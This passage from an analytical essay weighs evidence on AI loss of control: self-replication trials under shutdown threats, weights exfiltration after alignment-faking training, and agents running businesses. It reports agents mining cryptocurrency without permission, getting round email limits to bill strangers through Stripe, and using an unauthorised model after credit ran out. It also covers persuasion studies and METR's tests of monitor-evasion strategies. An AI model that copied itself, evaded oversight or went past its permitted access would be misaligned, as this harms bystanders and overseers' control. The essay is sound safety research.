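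The second setting makes it harder to call Claude the safe model. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available.

| Model | Setting | Replication rate | Overuse rate | Copies counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Rising demand | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rising demand | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Threat of shutdown | 80% | 0% | 0 |
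| Claude Sonnet 4 | Threat of shutdown | 100% | 90% | 63 |

The ranking of the two models reversed. The operator had asked Claude to keep the service running, and the researchers counted moving to a separate deployment as success, so Claude's increase does not show a desire to survive. Qwen's zero is hard to interpret. Qwen started copies in 80% of trials, but the study counts none of them, and Qwen never managed to move to a separate deployment, so it may have lacked skill rather than shown restraint.

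An agent can also break a rule and still have an overuse rate of zero, as a variation on the first setting shows. Zhang and colleagues told agents not to use any of the cluster's resources but still required them to fix the service. They write that the Claude models then stopped replicating, but their table shows this only for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials. Its overuse rate stayed at zero because it never made more copies than the job needed, even though the new rule allowed none. This is weak evidence of misbehaviour because the two instructions conflicted.

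Any estimate of a model's propensity to self-replicate therefore has to specify the situation in which it was measured. A model's behavior under rising demand did not predict its behavior under threat of shutdown, and neither would be much evidence of how an agent would behave if it had found a way out of its maker's control.

### Results that would count for each side

People who doubt that a capable AI would take control should change their minds most if an agent copied itself onto defended systems, without anyone prompting it, and kept replicating after people discovered it. The laboratory tests lack all three of these conditions.

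Success against well-maintained systems whose staff watch for intruders would mostly raise A. It would also lower confidence in D, the chance that people detect an attempt in time.

An unprompted attempt at self-replication would be evidence about whether an AI able to take control is likely to do so. Air and colleagues cite the AI Security Institute as finding no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured success at replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after being trained on documents describing a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without such training, the rate was 0.5%. Live Science describes an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency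 without permission. That comes closer to acquiring resources unprompted, though mining cryptocurrency is not replication.

Whether copies survive discovery depends on how fast they spread and how fast people remove them. Let n be the number of suitable machines that a copy attacks before somebody removes it, and q the chance that each attack produces a working copy. The average number of new copies is then

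R = n × q,

and the population grows only if R is above 1. At Qwen3.5's 6% on the third computer, a copy would have to attack 17 machines. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation needs ten days to detect an intruder, so there would be plenty of time. The scarce thing is suitable machines, and Air and colleagues think that finding them is probably the main obstacle. Once people know about the attack, they can remove copies sooner and repair the weakness, which lowers both n and q. A result would be alarming if R stayed above 1 after they had done so.

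Agents that can replicate but pass up real opportunities to do so, or that try and lose every copy, would be evidence against a takeover. A model that cannot replicate gives no evidence of restraint. If an agent makes no attempt in 1,000 independent chances, its true rate of attempts is probably below about 0.3%, but at 0.3% a million chances would still produce 3,000 attempts. The evidence could be weaker still if agents recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

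*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. It adds that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. Nobody can safely release a replicating agent on the public internet to see whether defenders can remove it, so the best evidence about whether an agent could survive after being discovered would probably come from a real incident.

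## AI agents running real businesses

An AI agent that had left its maker's control would have to steal computers or earn money to rent them. Karnofsky expects copies of an AI to earn this kind of income. Since 2025, several companies have given agents real money and a business to run, and most of those businesses have lost money.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic instructed the agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack.

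Humans did all the physical work. Staff of Andon Labs, a safety-testing company that ran the project with Anthropic, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The customers were real, but nearly all worked for Anthropic, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which were popular in the office, for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from the fridge next to it. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into many discount codes. When one pointed out that a 25% discount for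 Anthropic employees made little sense because they were 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. By then the business ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to routine procedures. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before ordering, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

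A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. One of its messages reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and misstated the remaining amount by about $64.

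The improved shop still depended on people. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment system, so that a human would check every purchase. Employees stopped it from making a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, which a 1958 American law forbids, and from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It was also easy to cheat. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they bankrupted it by persuading the agent to give away its whole stock. An agent this easy to cheat would soon be unable to pay for its own computers.

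### A simulated year

Andon Labs also runs a simulated shop, *Vending-Bench 2*, to compare models on equal terms. Each model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model cannot pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs.

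In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with a balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the leader's balance. The balances don't account for the cost of running the models.

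In another version, several models compete on the same street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The rules allowed the agents to cooperate, so this was not misbehaviour as defined here, although price-fixing between real companies is usually illegal.

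### Real businesses in 2026

On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and games, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. Luna also made mistakes. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and that it once failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days.

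After five months the account held $61,186, according to profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts sales at about $20,000 and the bill for Anthropic's models at about the same, which left nothing for rent, wages or stock. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Luna had calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, and it was taking about $130.

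The true loss is probably larger than the fall in the account. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, and the AI bill brings the total to $57,500. If all the sales went into the account, Luna had spent about $58,800 from it, which leaves only $1,300 for stock, decorating and several months of wages. Andon Labs almost certainly paid some of the bills with other money.

In August the shop made headlines because Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna played a smaller part than the headlines suggested. It had written an attendance policy and lost track of it until someone at Andon Labs told it to look. It first recommended a formal warning. The human manager then asked it to consider whether the worker was really right for the shop, which Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, admitted was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, and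 people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Jay Barmann, in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (2026), sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That is a reason to distrust the drama of the story more than the accounts of what happened, since those accounts hardly make the company look good.

Newer models did no better in a shorter test. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five real online businesses. Each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a browser, and all 15 lost money (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

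| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It asked for human help 21 times and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Fable's result is more informative because Fable found things people wanted, such as funeral programmes printed the same day. It spent about $1,711, mostly on advertising, and earned $698. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, and Fable would have come close to breaking even. These figures exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

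Three days is a short time to build a business, and the Christmas season distorts the market. The results are reasonable evidence that current models cannot reliably start a profitable business in a few days, and weaker evidence about what they could do in a year. A shop may also be a poor choice of business for an agent that is much better at writing software than at selling goods. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a test closer to that strength, in which an agent ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent improved the code, but found no new revenue and lost $447.

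Agents already handle larger sums when people give them the money. Inc. Russia describes two founders in Helsinki who supplied about $500,000 to build a laboratory and whose agent is coordinating the construction, buying equipment and dealing with contractors. If the worry is that control could pass to AI without an attempt to seize it, this kind of arrangement is more relevant than Luna's ability to sell a board game.

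### Resources nobody offered

All these agents were told to make money. An agent that takes resources without such orders is better evidence about T, the chance that a system tries to gain control. The best-known case is ROME, an Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency, according to Live Science. Mining turns computing power directly into money without the need to attract customers or price stock, so it avoids most of the tasks at which the shop-running agents failed. But we can't estimate a rate from one case, and taking computing power falls far short of trying to take control.

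Agents with orders to make money have also gone further than their operators wanted. In August 2026 Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents, gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as it could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the only revenue after 72 hours was $5 that one agent had paid itself. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had set up a service that checked people's published code for problems. When email providers limited its messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would email the recipients. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning text, the agent wrote that this might be too aggressive, then called it a legitimate sales action. An agent running on Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of invoices and filled job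 seekers' inboxes with advertisements.

The people who received these messages noticed first. Some wrote back to complain, and one job seeker started a public discussion about the spam. Bottleneck Labs then stopped the agents and cancelled every invoice they had sent. Its staff had been recording everything the agents did, but acted only after outsiders complained.

Whether this was misbehaviour is debatable, because the agents knew they were getting around a limit on email, but their instructions set no limits on how to earn money. It shows that an agent can pursue an assigned goal past a deliberate barrier, but not that agents want money for themselves. The same experiment contains evidence that they don't, since almost every agent chose to spend most of the 72 hours paused, including one that paused for more than 40 hours in a row. A system that sought resources without end would be unlikely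 to do that.

### What money can buy

With money, an agent could get much of what it lacks by renting computing power and paying people to do physical work. Few people ask whether a customer who pays on time is human. Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone and paid them when they finished.

It is easier for an agent to spend money than to get authorization to spend it, though. Petersson told reporters that Andon Labs had to sign the shop's lease. The company also obtained the permits, and it legally employs the staff Luna chose. In the 77-hour test, the bank accounts were provided as part of the experiment. Even the one-agent venture in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, which had a budget of $100, began with a human opening the accounts and supplying a prepaid card.

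Each of these people and institutions can refuse. A bank can freeze an account, a landlord can end a lease, and a cloud company can close an account and stop the programs running on it. These veto points raise S, the chance that people stop an attempt once they have detected it. An agent also has little protection if someone cheats it. A human shopkeeper can sue a supplier who takes the money and sends nothing, but an agent would need a person or a company to bring the case.

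They are weaker against an agent willing to lie or to work through others. In the 77-hour test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so. The selfie check that models failed in the AI Security Institute's tests is stricter than these forms. An agent could avoid such checks by paying a person to open the account. Cryptocurrency would let it hold money without a bank, but it would still need someone willing to accept cryptocurrency for computers or labour.

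### An agent that pays its own way

The most important observation would be an agent that pays for its own operation for months with no human sponsor. Its income would have to cover its computing, goods and advertising, without anyone making up its losses or lending it accounts. One lucky sale would be unlikely to explain several months of self-support.

None of these agents came close to supporting itself. Bottleneck Labs spent an average of about $400 on running each of its seven models, but each agent had only $300, so the average one would have run out of money before the three days were over if it had paid for its own computing. Project Vend's second phase had profitable weeks, but Anthropic supplied the premises and the customers, and people still approved the purchases.

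An agent that covered its own costs should trouble Narayanan and Kapoor in particular, because a sponsor who can withdraw support is the simplest form of the control they rely on. Such an agent would raise A and lower S. If its owner had told it to become self-supporting, it would provide little evidence about T unless it kept trading after the owner told it to stop.

The losses so far are reason to doubt that today's models could fund an escape through honest business. They are much weaker evidence about the more capable AI that Karnofsky imagines, since Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. Petersson was pleased that Luna treated its staff kindly, letting 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, but noted that more ruthless models had made more money in Andon Labs' simulations. If that also holds in real businesses, the first agents to support themselves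 may treat workers and customers worse than Luna did.

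## Experiments on AI persuasion

The agents that ran shops needed people to sign leases and open bank accounts. An AI trying to take control would need people too, at least at first, and if it could not pay them it might persuade them. Human allies would raise A and probably lower S. Since 2025 researchers have found that the best chatbots are better than trained humans at changing people's minds in a written conversation. It is much less clear how many people outside a paid study would have that conversation.

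In a large 2025 study published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, that is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". According to the paper, many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

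The other study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Science* and compared 19 models. The training methods and instructions that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

Neither study tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

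In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with an AI or a human, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included a random sample of online workers and the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament. There were also 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Professional canvassers, who talk to strangers on behalf of charities and other causes, also took part. They had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations. The best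 performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These are points on the agreement scale, so a gain of 10 does not mean 10% of people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human.

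The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

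The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at about the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

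Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is relevant to D as well as A, because people who cannot tell that an AI is misleading them will not report it.

The design favoured the AI in some respects. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, and everyone was talking to a stranger in writing. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might be more persuasive.

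### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

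Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has now clearly outperformed trained people at persuasion, but this does not refute the prediction as worded, because giving part of an unexpected pound to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests. A fair test would have an AI and professional salespeople each try to talk participants into a bad investment, with small stakes that the researchers paid back afterwards.

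In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026.

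The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the later experiment. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion and the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from so few conditions. With 15 conditions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result is a good reason not to predict behaviour from opinion surveys, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

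Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, but opinions moved most among people who did not. An AI seeking allies might therefore find it easier to mobilise people who already agree with it than to convert opponents. The actions also required little sacrifice, and a person who will sign a petition may not be willing to lose a job or break a law.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

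Advertisements are a more practical comparison than world champion debaters, because political campaigns rarely send such debaters to talk to individual voters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a real 30- to 60-second advertisement.

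On the minimum wage, the chatbots gained 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier experiment. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least, but even Grok 4 did better than the advertisements.

The earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, found no consistent difference between chatbots and advertisements. It used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The models tested in August 2025 typically wrote 614. This fits the idea that AI persuades by the sheer volume of information it provides.

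Other results from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations were no more persuasive when the AI cited more sources and numbers, but they were much more persuasive when it urged people to do something, such as call their representative. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and an AI may be more likely to suggest an action to someone who is already being persuaded. The experiment that slowed the AI down is stronger evidence because it changed the AI's output directly, but it changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once.

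### From a conversation to a population

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part. A rough estimate of what persuasion could do outside a study has four factors:

people persuaded = reach × willingness × effect × persistence.

Reach is the number of people the AI can contact, and willingness is the share of them who will have a real conversation with it. Effect is how much the share who support the AI's side rises immediately after the conversation. Persistence is the fraction of that rise that remains when they vote or act.

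An election in April 2026 supplies realistic numbers for the first two. A group backing the liberal judge Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's Supreme Court had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied, which is about 0.91%. For the other two factors, an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, can stand in. Support for an immigration policy rose by about 13 percentage points after a conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, so persistence was about 38%. Then

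1,100,000 × 0.0091 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 500 people.

Taylor won by a large margin, so 500 votes would not have changed the result. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured effect on votes and choosing a judge is not the same as judging a policy. But it shows that the low reply rate limits the total more than the AI's persuasiveness does. An AI twice as persuasive would have gained another 500 people, whereas the original AI would have gained about 54,000 if everyone had replied.

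Other attempts to start conversations had similar results. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns, said 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts.

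The effects of persuasion mostly fade over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their contest between AI and expert persuaders. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. A campaign that texts people the week before a vote would lose much less of its effect, but an AI that needed loyal supporters for years would have to keep talking to them.

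### What each persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of winning one voter. Their unpaid Meta advertisements produced conversations at $3.68 each, including about five cents to run the model. If a conversation raises support by five percentage points in the long run, 20 conversations gain one supporter for about $74. Recruiting people through a survey website cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per supporter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version puts the range at $48 to $75 per supporter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising.

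The comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that an advertisement has only 1% as much effect in real life as in a survey, where participants have to watch it and pay attention. At five cents a view, that gives the $100 per voter. But 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, a voter won by advertising would cost about $7. The researchers did not reduce the chatbots' effect in the same way. If chatbot conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, a voter won by chatbot would cost roughly $340 to $530.

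These figures therefore do not show that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and conclude that conventional campaigning is still easier to scale. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, whereas the survey website had about 110,000 active American users. The newer models beat advertisements by roughly 1.5 to 1 on immigration, but that lead would not change the conclusion.

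Ben Tappin, a political scientist who worked on both 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, makes the general argument in the title of a 2025 paper, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*. Messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those who do. Very few people will talk to a political chatbot for ten or fifteen minutes unless somebody pays them, and making the chatbot cleverer does not change that.

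### People who already talk to AI

However, more than a billion people already use AI by choice, so nobody has to text them and hope for an answer. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about a quarter of Americans used chatbots every day and another quarter used them less often. Users may also talk to the same system for months, which could renew a fading persuasive effect, and some become attached to a particular model, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

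Most of these conversations are not about politics, though. In an October 2026 Pew survey, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. (Another survey, which asked the question differently, found 40%.) Eight per cent of about 260 million adults is roughly 21 million people. If chatbots moved 1% of them towards the same side, that would be 210,000 votes, about 400 times the Wisconsin estimate, even though the effect per person would be far weaker.

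The overall effect then depends on whether the chatbots push in one direction. Just before the midterm elections in November 2026, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five closely contested states send the same political questions from their own accounts. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could draw on its memory of earlier chats, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, and memory made an extra difference of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This slant could make people a little more partisan, but much of it would cancel out across a country.

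A week after the vote, the same team used another 167 people's accounts to ask ChatGPT whom the account holder should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats (Princeton CITP, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026). It also no longer cited the official voting-information source that had appeared in 78% of its answers to such questions before the election. OpenAI may have applied special safeguards for the campaign and then removed them, but the audit cannot establish that.

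Those safeguards may also have been weaker in longer conversations. In October, Yale researchers let about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly question four systems however they liked. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Matching a candidate to views a person already holds is closer to advice than to persuasion, but the results show that many people will let an AI take part in the decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who asked Claude how to keep out a Republican candidate. Claude told her to back the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat.

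Some models have strong political preferences beneath their safeguards. The research studio Convovo used the developer interface to ask two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The public versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question. A company could probably tilt its chatbot's answers on purpose, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues also raise. The company would then gain the power, which is a serious problem but a different one from an AI gaining control.

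Chatbots can also affect an election by mistake. In October, researchers tested seven of them and found that 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a registration deadline that was too late (NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026)). Anthropic, whose model Claude made many of the errors, replied that part of the testing had used the developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off.

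### Measuring influence outside a study

Campaigns used AI persuasion widely in 2026. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told Javaid in July that it was aiming to work with more than 100 campaigns and had signed up about half that many. Yet no one has published a measured change in votes caused by AI persuasion. In an earlier trial, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave some Californians an AI guide to the November 2024 ballot measures and found no clear effect on whether or how participants said they had voted. The guide was meant to inform people, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that tries to persuade them.

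The lack of evidence from real campaigns is also only weak evidence that there was no effect, because an effect would be hard to detect. Suppose that 1% of the people who receive a text have a conversation, and that each conversation raises support by five points. Support among everyone who received the text rises by only 0.05 points. A campaign would need about 16 million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that by comparing people who were texted with people who weren't. If it instead waited until people replied, and then randomly chose who talked to the persuasive AI and who got a plain factual answer, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough. The Wisconsin campaign had three times as many replies as that. American ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to ask people how they voted, but public records would show whether they had voted.

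A result of this kind, or a similar one for purchases or a government decision, would show that AI persuasion works outside a paid study. It should matter most to people who accept the laboratory findings but think, like Tappin, that few people will engage. It would still be evidence about A. In every experiment here, somebody told the AI whom to persuade and of what, so none provides evidence about T.

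If an AI tried to change people's decisions for an aim nobody had given it, such as keeping itself in service or getting more computing power, that would be evidence about whether an AI able to take control is likely to do so. One confirmed case would be more useful than another large survey experiment, even if the attempt failed. Investigators would have to rule out that the AI was following an instruction or just agreeing with its users, which is difficult when a chatbot normally gives advice.

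Such an AI might not need a large audience either. Tappin's objection is about mass persuasion and has little force when the AI only has to persuade the engineer who reviews its work or the manager who decides whether to shut it down. Reading what the AI writes is part of their job, so nearly all of them would be willing to do it. But unlike a survey participant with a mild opinion about a policy, they have reason to be suspicious, colleagues to consult and a lot to lose. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk such a person into breaking a security rule.

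## METR's inspection of agents inside four AI companies

AI companies often use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time outsiders know very little about what it can do. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read that model's raw chain of thought. Each also shared private information about how its staff used and monitored agents. METR published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

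The report is about rogue deployments, which are much smaller events than takeovers. An agent inside an AI company would already have access to weights and chips, so it would mainly have to start copies that nobody knew about and stop people from finding them or switching them off.

METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). Means concern ability, while motive and opportunity concern likelihood. These categories don't exactly match the four factors, because METR counts skill at hiding as part of an agent's means, and in the formula that skill lowers D.

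METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases its assessment on six key facts, two under each heading. In each pair, one fact makes a rogue deployment more plausible and the other makes it less plausible.

### Means

Agents already did a lot of the engineering at these companies. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, reports that Google told METR its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". When agents could easily check their own progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

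Agents did much worse when they could not use trial and error. They were weak at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs, which fits the record of the AI shopkeepers. Agents that tried to hide their actions sometimes disguised their commands in ways that made the commands more conspicuous.

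METR's David Rein described 16 strategies that would defeat Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 items, random guessing would usually get between 11 and 21 right, so a model with modest skill could look as if it were guessing. But inventing a good strategy is probably harder than recognising one.

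### Motive

The most likely reason for an agent to start a rogue deployment in early 2026 was to finish its work. Companies usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task, and more would improve its chance of completing the task. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to use the older model GPT-3.5 to solve a problem. The account had run out of credit, so the agent noted that the scoring covered only its answers and used a free model it had found online.

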